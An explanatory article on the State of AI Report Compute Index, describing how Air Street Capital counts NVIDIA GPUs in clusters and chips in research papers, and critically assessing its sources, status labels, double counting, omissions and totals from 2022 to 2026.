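# The State of AI Report Compute Index: how Air Street Capital counts AI chips and clusters

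## What the Compute Index is and where it came from

The State of AI Report Compute Index is a free web page of charts about the hardware behind artificial intelligence. Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm, has run it since 2022 with the search company Zeta Alpha. Half of it shows how many processors from NVIDIA, the American chip designer, are in the computing clusters of companies, cloud providers and national research centres. The rest shows how many AI research papers mention each kind of chip.

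As of autumn 2026, the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* page has nine charts. Four show GPUs by holder, one for each family of NVIDIA hardware (A100, Hopper, Blackwell and Grace-Blackwell). A fifth shows the computing capacity that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to buy or rent. It is measured in gigawatts (billions of watts of electrical power) because the companies announce such deals in that unit. The other four use mentions of chips in research papers to compare NVIDIA with its rivals, split NVIDIA's mentions by chip, follow six chip start-ups, and match chips to research topics. The GPU and gigawatt data run to 1 October 2026 and most of the paper counts to 1 September, but the chart of research topics dates from June 2025.

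### GPUs, clusters and chip generations

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to render images and video, and AI and scientific computing have since become common uses, according to a UK government evidence annex on computing. GPUs suit AI training because it mostly consists of repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers, which splits easily into pieces that run at the same time.

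One GPU is far too slow to train a leading model, so companies network thousands of them into a cluster. Each GPU does part of the computation and exchanges partial results with the others. Clusters also run finished models to answer users' prompts. A bigger cluster can serve more people at once or use more computation for each answer.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020. The same run could finish in under two hours on Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built, according to *AI Supercomputers* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Developers have also used the extra speed to train models with more computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, reports that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It describes systems of up to 200,000 chips that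 cost billions of dollars and need as much power as a medium-sized city.

A cluster's power depends on the performance of its chips as well as their number. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading clusters has grown 2.5 times a year since 2019, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip have both grown 1.6 times a year. A plain count of GPUs would miss the gains in performance per chip, which is a good reason to chart each generation separately, as Air Street does. Epoch AI calculates a cluster's total performance by multiplying the performance of one chip by the number of chips, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cautions that this theoretical figure does not necessarily match the cluster's usefulness for large training runs.

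NVIDIA releases a new generation of chips every two or three years. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) found in *State of AI Report* that the V100, from 2017, was still the most used chip in AI research, followed by the A100, from 2020. They expected the forthcoming H100 to deliver nine times the training performance of the A100. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, along with the later H200 and the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with Grace, NVIDIA's general-purpose processor.

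Blackwell came next. Buyers can get Blackwell GPUs on their own, as the B200 and B300, or joined to Grace processors, as the GB200 and GB300. Most ship with Grace processors, in a rack called the NVL72 that holds 72 GPUs. Air Street now calls the older A100 a legacy generation with no new builds. Some owners are retiring their A100s, but many are still running.

### The makers and their business

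Nathan Benaich started the State of AI Report, an annual survey of AI research, industry, politics and safety, in 2018. He wrote it with the investor Ian Hogarth until 2022 and has written it alone since 2023. He is also the founder and general partner of Air Street Capital, which publishes the report. According to *Full Reference for LLMs*, a text for AI systems on the report's website, Air Street invests $500,000 to $10 million at a time in "AI-first" companies in the United States and Europe. Its sectors include developer tools and infrastructure, biotechnology, security and defence. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey among Benaich's investments.

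The report is free to read, and its Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse it with credit. Its makers call it independent and, in State of AI Report's *About the State of AI*, contrast it with vendor-sponsored reports. Benaich writes that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, but this doesn't rule out a stake in the industry. The 2022 edition, for example, graded one of the report's own forecasts as correct because a start-up called Adept had been founded. Two months later Air Street Press' *Your guide to AI* (2022), the firm's newsletter, described Adept as an Air Street portfolio company.

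Nothing suggests that Air Street has inflated the number of GPUs in a German supercomputer, and it is hard to see why a start-up investor would want to. Its interest as an investor is easier to see in the questions it chooses. Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* presents its paper counts alongside a comparison of investment returns. Investors had put $6 billion into NVIDIA's challengers since 2016, and their stake was worth $31 billion by October 2024. The same $6 billion in NVIDIA shares would have been worth $120 billion.

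Zeta Alpha supplies only the paper counts, which come from its searchable index of AI papers. The cluster figures come mainly from company statements, public registers of supercomputers and trade publications.

### Versions, 2022 to 2026

Most likely the first version of the index was, in substance, a set of slides in the State of AI Report of 11 October 2022, and the web page followed within two months. The report had slides on chips in papers and one slide that charted "current" A100s and "future" H100s by holder. Air Street Press later dated the launch of the index to that edition, but the firm's newsletter of 4 December 2022 announced the index by name as something new. On the same day, Zeta Alpha took the paper counts for version 2, which it presented in Zeta Alpha's *State of AI Report* post as an update to data from mid-October. A month later, Air Street Press' *The State of AI* (2023)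 referred to a "V1" and still called the collaboration with Zeta Alpha new.

| Date | Version | Clusters and capacity | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Slides in the annual report | A100s in place, H100s planned | First counts by chip |
| December 2022 | v2 | Ranking of AI supercomputers | Live counts, with Huawei's Ascend 910 |
| October 2023 | No number | Chart of disclosed H100 clusters | V100 still the most-cited chip |
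| Early 2024 | v3 | Updated H100 clusters | Final 2023 counts |
| Around the start of 2025 | No number | No new cluster data | Final 2024 counts, with Apple, AMD and Groq |
| June 2025 | v4 | More A100 and Hopper clusters | Research topics by chip |
| By July 2026 | v5 and v6 | No record found | No record of v5; v6 had the same counts as v7 |
| July 2026 | v7 | Blackwell, status labels, gigawatts | Counts to 1 June 2026 |
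| October 2026 | No number | Data to 1 October 2026, with a source list | Counts to 1 September 2026 |

Early updates followed the news. Version 3 came out a few days after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told investors how many H100s the company would have by the end of 2024. Air Street Press (2024) took this as a sign that Meta was probably among the world's largest GPU operators. But Zuckerberg was describing planned purchases, which are hard to place on a chart of existing clusters.

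Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025) added national machines in Sweden, Saudi Arabia and Germany, one Microsoft cluster and two of NVIDIA's own, each with a link to its source. It also introduced the chart of research topics. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled 6,356 papers from the first five months of 2025 by subject, and the chart compares the mix of subjects for each chip with the mix across all the papers. Robotics made up a much larger share of the papers using the Jetson, NVIDIA's small low-power computer, than of all the papers, and language models made up a larger share of those using AMD's MI300.

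No announcement of v5 has turned up. The only trace of v6 is a remark in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the post for v7, that the paper counts are "unchanged from v6". Those counts run to 1 June 2026, so v6 can have come out only a few weeks before v7. Air Street may have revised the live page without publishing a post. Some of what looks new in v7 could therefore have arrived in v5 or v6.

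The index that Air Street described in July 2026 was much larger than the June 2025 version. It had separate charts for Blackwell and Grace-Blackwell, and it labeled GPUs as "deployed" if they were in place, "installing" if they were on their way in, and "announced" if they had only been promised or ordered. As Air Street Press put it, "A GPU order is not a cluster." The 2022 slide had made a rough version of this distinction by separating current A100s from future H100s. By 2026 the distinction was essential because announced projects made up most of the Grace-Blackwell total.

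The gigawatt chart, which Air Street Press called new in July, covers AI developers and their contracts. Developers rent much of their computing power, so a chart of chip holders can leave out the companies that train the models. The gigawatt chart is also the only one, apart from the paper counts, that covers chips from NVIDIA's competitors, including Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

The October 2026 update came with State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, a page that goes through the charts entry by entry, with 11 entries for the A100 and 26 for Hopper. The 2023 H100 chart covered technology companies, from Google down to the translation firm DeepL. The holders on the 2026 list include two drug companies, Roche and Eli Lilly, and the trading firm Jane Street. The sources range from supercomputer registers and stock-market filings to a post by Elon Musk on X. A companion page covers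 interpretation, and the State of AI Report site guide describes it as 24 sourced answers on topics such as GPU lifetimes and how to read the counts.

### The stated purpose

Air Street has somewhat narrowed its stated aim for the index. In its December 2022 newsletter, it promised "tracking and ranking all public and private AI supercomputers". By the final 2024 figures, the goal was to track the size of the largest GPU systems in public clouds, private clouds and national facilities. The narrower goal is more realistic, since no outsider can list every private cluster.

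The stated reason for measuring has changed too. In an older introduction to the page, which survives as a quotation in beSpacific's blog entry *State of AI Report Compute Index*, Air Street Capital wrote that cluster sizes and chip popularity help to "take a temperature check on the rate of progress of AI systems". The reasoning is that models need computing power, so growth in hardware should indicate something about growth in ability. In the October 2026 introduction, Air Street Capital says more modestly that clusters and paper counts together "show how the infrastructure used to train and run AI is evolving". It no longer offers hardware as a gauge of how capable AI has become.

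Since v2, the makers have consistently justified the paper counts by arguing that researchers adopt chips early, so the chips in their papers should be a leading indicator of what industry will use. In v7 they added that the counts are not a complete measure of computing inside closed laboratories or behind paid online services.

In *Full Reference for LLMs*, Benaich writes that the index monitors "chip access policies" as well as GPU deployments, but none of the nine charts covers policy.

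The project has also dealt with concentration, the idea that a few parties hold most of the world's AI computing power, though this does not appear in any of these statements of purpose. The 2022 slide compared companies' clusters with national supercomputers, and *Fortune* profiled the report that autumn with a focus, in the newsletter's words, on "centralisation of AI compute". The web page for Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2022* has a section headed "Open research still depends on concentrated hardware". A good sample of large clusters might be enough for a temperature check, but a claim about concentration also depends on the clusters missing from the charts.

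## How the index counts a cluster

Air Street charts a cluster only if somebody has published a number for it. It starts from a disclosure, such as a press release or a stock-market filing, and identifies the cluster's NVIDIA chip, which determines the chart it appears on. If the source gives racks or servers, Air Street converts them into GPUs. It then credits the GPUs to an owner or operator, marks them as deployed, installing or announced, and records the source. Most of these steps take some judgement.

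### From press release to bar

Project Ceiba is a supercomputer that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, hosts for NVIDIA's own research. The plan in November 2023 was to use 16,384 GH200s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS upgrades Project Ceiba to feature 20,736 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs*, which would have put Ceiba on the Hopper chart. A few months later, Amazon announced a switch to Blackwell in *AWS and NVIDIA Extend Collaboration to Advance Generative AI Innovation* (2024).

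The announcement gives conflicting GPU counts for Ceiba. Its main text lists 20,736 B200 GPUs and 10,368 Grace processors in NVL72 racks, but the summary at the top lists 20,736 "GB200 Superchips". AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* describes a superchip as a module with two Blackwell GPUs and one Grace processor, so the summary's figure would mean 41,472 GPUs.

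The Grace processors settle the matter. An NVL72 rack holds 36 of them and 72 GPUs, so:

10,368 Grace processors ÷ 36 per rack = 288 racks

288 racks × 72 GPUs per rack = 20,736 GPUs

The index has the same two figures, 288 racks and 20,736 GPUs. Air Street credits them to AWS, although NVIDIA is the user. The source list doesn't give the entry's status, so readers have to get it from the chart. The entry may now be too low. According to AWS's *Project Ceiba* page, which repeats the superchip mistake, the machine now includes some GB300s as well. AWS doesn't give a number for them, and Air Street hasn't added any.

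The same arithmetic offers a rough check on other entries. A cluster made up only of full NVL72 racks should have a GPU count divisible by 72. Jane Street's 4,032 GPUs would fill exactly 56 racks. The counts for the cloud company Lambda (10,000) and the French AI developer Mistral (13,800) aren't divisible by 72, so they are probably rounded. The count for CoreWeave, another cloud company, isn't either, at 8,192. Air Street took that figure from a benchmark result, so it may cover only the GPUs used in the test and not the whole cluster.

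### The trouble with "GPU dies"

State of AI Report's source list describes the Grace-Blackwell figures as counts of "GPU dies", with 72 to a rack, but an NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 144 dies. A die is a single piece of silicon, and NVIDIA builds every Blackwell GPU from two connected dies that work as one.

The numbers in the index are counts of GPUs, and only the wording is wrong, though it is accurate for the GH200 because a Hopper GPU has a single die. Air Street probably wanted to make clear that it counts both GPUs in a superchip.

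Counting GPUs is better than counting dies, because switching to dies would double every Blackwell bar and leave the Hopper bars unchanged, even if nobody installed another GPU. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) also treats a GPU with several dies as one GPU.

### How good the evidence is

Air Street describes its counts for national facilities as exact, and those for large companies as best-available estimates or announced commitments. The evidence varies more than this description indicates. The kinds of evidence below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest.

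| Kind of evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published count for a national facility | JUPITER, Germany: 23,536 GH200s | May miss later additions |
| Company filing | Yotta, India: 8,192 H100s | Covers only what the company chooses or has to disclose |
| Company announcement | Roche: 2,176 Blackwell GPUs | Often a round number or a plan |
| Press report | Voltage Park, United States: 24,000 H100s | May rest on the company's word or on unnamed sources |
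| Estimate by a research firm | Colossus 1: 30,000 GB200s | Outsiders often can't check the method |
| Executive's social media post | Colossus 2 | No supporting documents |

Filings deserve more trust than press releases because companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Filings also tend to separate what is running from what is on order. In the filing behind the Yotta entry, Nidar Infrastructure confirmed that all 8,192 H100s were operational and listed another 10,240 newer GPUs as ordered. Nidar withdrew its share registration in January 2026. Air Street found no confirmation that the newer GPUs had arrived, and left them out.

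Published counts for national facilities are usually the best evidence in the index, but Air Street can still miscopy them. Air Street Press' June 2025 list showed 752 H100s for Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping University in Sweden. The October 2026 list shows 752 A100s and gives the source as "Prior State of AI Compute Index".

NSC, the centre that runs Berzelius, says on its *Berzelius* page that the machine has 94 servers with eight A100s each, or 752 in total. NAISS's *Berzelius Compute*, on the portal where Swedish researchers apply for computing time, gives the same total. The index therefore had the right number of chips but the wrong model. Air Street has since corrected the model, but it still cites the June 2025 post, which lists H100s, instead of NSC's page.

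Berzelius also has 16 newer servers with eight H200s each. These 128 GPUs are missing from the Hopper chart, perhaps because NSC describes them on its page as still in a pilot phase. Their small number can't be the reason, since the A100 chart includes Gadi, an Australian machine with 16 GPUs.

### Owners and renters

The index counts each GPU under the party that owns or operates it, not under a party that rents it. For example, it lists Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, under SpaceXAI, its name for xAI, which owns the site and is now part of SpaceX. Air Street splits the site's GPUs between two charts, with 200,000 H100s and H200s on one and 30,000 GB200s on the other.

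In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of the site's capacity. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives this as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. If Air Street had also given Anthropic a bar for these GPUs, the total would have included them twice.

But the rule also means that the bars don't show who uses a cluster. Someone who looks only at them would think that SpaceXAI uses Colossus 1 for its own models and that Anthropic has no NVIDIA GPUs. The lease appears in a note under the Hopper chart and as 0.3 gigawatts in the chart of contracted capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists the owner and the user separately.

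The label "owner/operator" also combines two roles that different parties sometimes fill. In those cases, Air Street may credit the operator rather than the owner. In South Korea, it credits the cloud companies NHN and Kakao with GPUs that they operate but the government procured. It also credits ChronoScale, an American operator, with the 6,144 H100s it leases.

The rule also doesn't prevent all double counting. NHN's 7,656 B200s are on the Blackwell chart as deployed. According to Air Street's note, they are also part of the 260,000 GPUs that the Grace-Blackwell chart shows as announced for South Korea, so adding the two charts together counts them twice. There may be a similar overlap at Nscale, a British data-centre company. It has promised Microsoft 200,000 GB300s, and its site for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal has a separate bar of 12,600. The source list doesn't show whether the larger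 figure includes the smaller one.

### Deployed, installing, announced

By October 2026 Air Street was fairly strict about which GPUs it counted as deployed. Oracle told investors that it had delivered 131,000 GPUs in one quarter to Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas where it leases hardware to OpenAI. Air Street counts these as installing, because delivered GPUs aren't necessarily running. It counts Sines as deployed because Nscale's stock-market filing lists the site as active, which the filing defines as online and earning revenue. If a start date passes without news, Air Street leaves the GPUs' status unchanged. Nscale's site at Glomfjord in Norway was due to start service in August 2025, and Air Street still lists its 2,304 GPUs as announced.

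Air Street Press was less careful in July, when it wrote that Mistral's 13,800 GB300s at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, were moving from "installing" to "live". In October it listed them as "installing" again. The latest evidence on the source list is a remark from March, when Mistral's technology chief said the company was still stabilising the first batch. An end-of-June target then passed without confirmation that the cluster was running.

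The July label may have been based on that target. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the project's lenders, had also given the second quarter of 2026 as the planned start. Air Street Press had drawn attention to the July total for deployed Grace-Blackwell GPUs passing 100,000, but without Mistral the total would have been about 86,000.

Mistral's entry may have a bigger gap. In a 2026 post, NVIDIA described the data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel as under construction, but said an earlier Mistral deployment of 18,000 GB200 "systems" was already operational. The index doesn't list that earlier deployment. NVIDIA doesn't explain whether a "system" means one GPU or a superchip with two.

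Air Street handled a doubtful plan in Malaysia better. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with the local firm Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Blackwell GPUs. The story relied on unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* repeated the Journal's caveat that the plan had yet to go through. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani was then running only about $100 million worth of hardware.

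In September Aolani announced that 22,000 new GPUs in early 2027 would bring its total to over 48,000. Subtracting the new GPUs leaves roughly 26,000, too few for a 36,000-GPU cluster to exist already. Air Street removed the cluster's bar and explained why on the source list. But Aolani now has no bar at all, even though its figures imply that it has about 26,000 GPUs of some kind.

### What has no bar

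Google, AWS, Microsoft and other cloud companies rent out Blackwell GPUs without disclosing how many they have. Air Street names these services on its source list but leaves the number of GPUs blank, and Air Street Press explains, "We do not invent cloud instance counts where vendors do not disclose them."

This is a good rule for any single entry, since a made-up number would be worse than none, but on a chart an unknown fleet looks the same as no fleet. Google has no bar on any of the four GPU charts. Microsoft's only Hopper entry is a 14,400-GPU machine called Eagle, which makes Microsoft look smaller than Voltage Park, a far smaller cloud company with 24,000 H100s. The order of the bars partly reflects how much each company chooses to publish.

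The GPU charts also leave out Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips, which are large omissions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centres built by Amazon and Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. Epoch AI (2026) also estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

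The index includes almost nothing from China. According to its notes, the Grace-Blackwell chart excludes "China-bound and export-restricted parts", and none of the four GPU lists includes a cluster in mainland China. Epoch AI includes Chinese clusters in its own data but hides their names and rounds their figures so that the owners have less reason to stop publishing.

### Why a GPU count is not a measure of computing power

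Even a complete count would treat an A100 and a GB300 as equals, although Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years. The usual solution is to convert each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's dense 8-bit operations per second)

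"8-bit" refers to the size of the numbers in the calculation. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication. Recent NVIDIA chips can run up to twice as fast on "sparse" data, where at least two of every four numbers are zero, but much AI work doesn't meet that condition.

Meta's Research SuperCluster, the largest entry on the A100 chart, has 16,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's datasheet gives the A100 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion, but with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the dense figure is half as large, or 1,979 trillion. So:

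16,000 × (624 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 5,045 H100-equivalents

Meta's cluster has more GPUs than Microsoft's Eagle, which has 14,400 H100s, but only about a third of its computing power. The asterisk can easily lead to an error, because using 624 divided by 3,958 as the conversion ratio would give Meta only about 2,500 H100-equivalents.

Newer chips count as more than one H100 each. AWS lists a GB200 superchip at 10,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 5,000 trillion for each of its two GPUs. Each GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the 30,000 GB200s at Colossus 1 count as about 76,000. Adding the site's 200,000 Hopper GPUs at one each gives 276,000, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. The GB200s are 13% of the site's GPUs but provide more than a quarter of its computing power.

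Air Street doesn't convert its figures to H100-equivalents, with one exception. The Hopper chart shows Tesla's Cortex cluster at about 66,000 "H100-equivalent", while the other bars show actual GPUs. This matters only if Cortex contains chips other than H100s and H200s, in which case its bar is in a different unit from the others.

H100-equivalents are theoretical figures that do not account for memory. The Colossus 1 estimate counts an H200 the same as an H100, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

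Epoch AI also uses performance to decide which clusters to include in its data. According to its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), a cluster from 2017 to 2024 qualifies if, when it started running, it had at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster. For later clusters, the threshold is 1,000 H100-equivalents. Suitable AI chips from any manufacturer count.

Air Street's lists have no stated minimum cluster size. They include a cluster of 72 GB200s at WhiteFiber, which started earning revenue from it in March 2026. This cluster, at about 180 H100-equivalents, would be far too small for Epoch AI to include. Mimer, a planned European machine with 400 GB200s, would barely qualify at about 1,010 H100-equivalents.

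A performance threshold excludes small machines, but large ones can also be missing from the data if their owners keep them secret. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2025 its data covered only 10–20% of the computing power in the world's GPU clusters, 20–37% of H100s, and under 4% of TPUs. Air Street's chart notes and source list include no such estimate, so readers can't tell from them what share of NVIDIA's GPUs the bars represent.

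## What the counts have shown from 2022 to 2026

In October 2023, a cluster of 10,000 H100s was among the largest that Air Street knew of. Three years later, it listed one site with 550,000 newer GPUs. Much of that growth is real, but the totals also change when Air Street finds an older cluster it had missed or changes what it accepts as evidence. Both have happened often enough that the series can't be read as a simple trend.

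Until July 2026, Air Street's announcements covered individual clusters and gave no overall totals. The October 2024 and October 2026 totals below are sums of the entries it listed. They count only deployed GPUs, except that the 2024 total also includes Meta's planned H100s.

| Date | Chips | Total | Leading entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 | None given | Tesla in fourth place |
| October 2023 | H100 | None given | Tesla, 10,000, one of the largest online |
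| October 2024 | H100 | At least 577,000 (sum) | Meta, 350,000 (planned) |
| June 2025 | Hopper | None given | JUPITER, 24,000, the largest addition |
| July 2026 | A100 | 41,208 | Meta, 16,000 |
| July 2026 | Hopper | 460,904 | Colossus 1, 200,000 |
| July 2026 | Blackwell | 20,024 | Deutsche Telekom, 10,000 |
| July 2026 | Grace-Blackwell | 100,128 | Together AI and Hypertec, 36,000 |
| October 2026 | A100 | 43,784 (sum) | Meta, 16,000 |
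| October 2026 | Hopper | 484,984 (sum) | Colossus 1, 200,000 |
| October 2026 | Blackwell | 43,944 (sum) | Deutsche Telekom, 10,000 |
| October 2026 | Grace-Blackwell | 667,784 (sum) | Colossus 2, 550,000 |

### From 2022 to 2025

The first chart, in October 2022, ranked holders by how many A100s they had, and Tesla came fourth. A year later, State of AI Report (2023) described larger A100 clusters at Tesla and Stability AI, which makes image generators, and new ones at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The 2022 slide had shown H100s only as future GPUs, but by the 2023 report some were running, and Tesla had switched on its 10,000 H100s that summer. The 2023 H100 chart included Google and the start-up Inflection, although neither had reached full scale.

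Planned clusters from this period often changed before they were built. The 2023 report mentioned that KAUST, a Saudi university, had allegedly bought more than 3,000 H100s for a supercomputer due by the end of that year. Air Street Press added the machine to the index in June 2025 with 2,800 H100s. The October 2026 index lists it with 2,800 GH200s instead.

In October 2024, State of AI Report (2024) found that the number of large A100 clusters had stayed constant while the industry spent its money on newer chips, mainly H100s. It listed 350,000 H100s at Meta, 100,000 at xAI and 35,000 at Tesla. Lambda, Oracle and Google were building clusters with a combined total of more than 72,000, and smaller companies, including DeepL and Hugging Face, had together built clusters with over 20,000. These figures add up to at least 577,000 H100s.

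The same report got one chip generation wrong. It cited the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's 10,752 GPUs as an example of the first GB200 (Grace-Blackwell) clusters going live, but Air Street now lists the same number of GPUs there as Hopper GH200s.

### Meta's 350,000 and 49,152

The 2024 and 2026 figures for Meta's H100s measure different things, so the drop from 350,000 to 49,152 does not mean that Meta lost 86% of them.

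The larger number started as a forecast for the whole company. Early in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told investors, in remarks quoted by Air Street Press, that "by the end of this year we'll have about 350k H100s". Sherwood News, a business news site, wrote in 2024 that Meta was "aiming" for this number. In October, with more than two months of the year left, the State of AI Report wrote that the largest H100 cluster "continues to be Meta's 350k", which treated the plan as a fact and the company's whole stock of chips as one cluster. A chart on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, then also treated the plan as a fact. It used the report's data to show how many H100s each company "owned", although its own caption described Meta's number as a plan to acquire them.

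Air Street's new, smaller figure for Meta covers two training clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which Meta described on its engineering blog. The old figure was a forecast of year-end purchases, which no longer qualifies because Air Street now requires a documented cluster. Air Street Press gave the new figure in July 2026 without mentioning the old one.

Nothing suggests that Meta's fleet shrank. Another Voronoi graphic, based on Epoch AI's estimates from chip sales, shows Meta with 400,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2024. Meta has since agreed to rent more capacity, including $35.2 billion worth from CoreWeave. The 49,152 figure is much better supported than the 350,000 figure, but it covers only two clusters and is almost certainly a much worse estimate of how many H100s Meta has.

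The change also distorts the total. The Hopper count appears to fall by a fifth, from at least 577,000 in October 2024 to 460,904 in July 2026. Without Meta, it rises by about 80%, from 227,000 to 411,752. Even that comparison is unreliable, because Google, Oracle, Lambda and the smaller companies held over 92,000 of the H100s counted in 2024, and none of them has a Hopper entry in October 2026. Of the holders named with their own figures in 2024, only xAI and Tesla can reasonably be compared. xAI went from 100,000 to 200,000, and Tesla from 35,000 to about 66,000 H100-equivalents.

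Air Street's figures for the big cloud companies show the same shift. In 2024 the report stated that Microsoft was buying between 700,000 and 1.4 million GPUs' worth of GB200 systems, Google 400,000 and AWS 360,000. The 2026 Grace-Blackwell list, which includes only clusters with a published size, had about 8,600 GPUs at Microsoft, 20,736 at AWS and none at Google.

### July 2026: a small installed base and a large pipeline

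In July 2026 Air Street published its totals by generation. Hopper was by far the largest, with 460,904 GPUs deployed and another 1,328 being installed. This was 11 times the A100 total, and Colossus 1 alone accounted for 43% of the Hopper total. There were still only 20,024 standalone Blackwell GPUs, half of them in Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich.

Most of the Grace-Blackwell hardware existed only as plans:

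| Status in July 2026 | Grace-Blackwell GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 100,128 | 5% |
| Installing | 308,640 | 15% |
| Announced | about 1.66 million | 80% |

A few large promises make up most of the announced figure. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, accounts for up to 600,000 GPUs, more than a third of the total, although its first phase is 18,000. South Korea's programme adds 260,000 and Nscale's promise to Microsoft adds 200,000. The entries can also change. Stargate Norway appeared in July with 100,000 announced GPUs but has no entry on the October source list.

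The July figure of 100,128 deployed chips is less certain than its precision suggests. Eight entries on the October list add up to exactly that number, so they are probably the ones it counts. The largest is a cluster of 36,000 GB200s from the cloud company Together AI and its partner Hypertec, and the list gives no start date or status for it. Another entry is Mistral's 13,800 chips, which Air Street later moved back to "installing". These two entries make up about half the July total.

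### October 2026: Colossus 2

Three months later, the combined total of the four deployed counts had roughly doubled, from 622,264 to 1,240,496 GPUs. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's second site in Memphis, accounts for 89% of the increase. Air Street listed it with 550,000 deployed GPUs, about five and a half times the July total for all Grace-Blackwell systems.

The entry is based on Elon Musk's X post of 25 September 2026, which State of AI Report quotes as "Colossus 2 is 110k GB200 and 440k GB300." Musk also wrote that he expected another 440,000 GPUs by November, which Air Street listed as announced. Air Street left out a further batch for December because it was conditional.

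Air Street was less careful with the 550,000. It lists Oracle's 131,000 delivered GPUs at Abilene only as installing, and Musk doesn't say in his sentence whether his GPUs are running. SpaceX reported bringing 220,000 GPUs online in its share prospectus of 12 June, the strongest document on the source list. By the standard it applied to Oracle, Air Street could have entered 220,000 as deployed and the other 330,000 as installing.

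The July figure for the site was probably too low. Air Street listed about 110,000 GPUs there as still being installed, even though the prospectus was already out. Some of the increase between July and October is therefore a late correction.

Electricity use provides a rough check on Musk's number. Colossus 1 supplies more than 300 megawatts for over 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, 550,000 GPUs would need about 750 megawatts, and probably more, since Blackwell GPUs draw more power than Hopper ones. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* put Colossus 2 at 350 to 400 megawatts in operation earlier in 2026, with a target of one gigawatt by the middle of the year. The 350 to 400 megawatts fits the prospectus figure well. Musk may still be right about September, but the site would have had to roughly double its power supply within months.

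The deployed share of the Grace-Blackwell hardware on the October list depends heavily on the figure used for Colossus 2. It is about a quarter if the site is counted at 550,000 GPUs and about 12% at 220,000. If the site is left out, the share is between 6% and 8%, not much higher than in July. That range depends on how one classifies two entries without a stated status.

The smaller increases are partly due to better searching. The A100 total rose by 2,576, although nobody is building new A100 clusters. That increase exactly matches two entries combined, about 2,000 GPUs at the Japanese company SoftBank, which had been running since September 2023, and 576 at the Swiss centre. The Hopper total rose by 24,080, probably in part because of SoftBank's 4,000 Hopper GPUs, in use since October 2024, and Yotta's 8,192 H100s, all running by November 2025.

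The standalone Blackwell count more than doubled, with eight new entries. Some of the added GPUs are new, such as the 6,144 B200s in a cluster that Firebird, a company in Armenia, opened on 8 August. But at least 7,000 of the 23,920 added GPUs were running before the July count, including 4,000 at Nebius in Israel and 2,176 at Roche. The increase therefore partly reflects when Air Street found out about GPUs rather than when they started running.

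### Contracted compute

Air Street's gigawatt chart shows the capacity promised to two AI developers. In July it listed 26 gigawatts for OpenAI and 6 for Anthropic. The deals in State of AI Report's October notes add up to 28.75 gigawatts for OpenAI and 13.3 for Anthropic.

| Developer | Supplier | Gigawatts | Basis or date | Counted in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | NVIDIA | At least 10 | Letter of intent | Yes |
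| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 | Term sheet, chips through 2029 | Yes |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 | Agreement | Yes |
| OpenAI | AWS | About 2 | February 2026 | No |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | 0.75 | January 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | 5 | Restated in May 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Up to 1 | Agreement | Yes |
| Anthropic | AWS | Up to 5 | Agreement | No |
| Anthropic | AMD | Up to 2 | July 2026 | No |
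| Anthropic | SpaceXAI | More than 0.3 | Lease from May 2026 | No |

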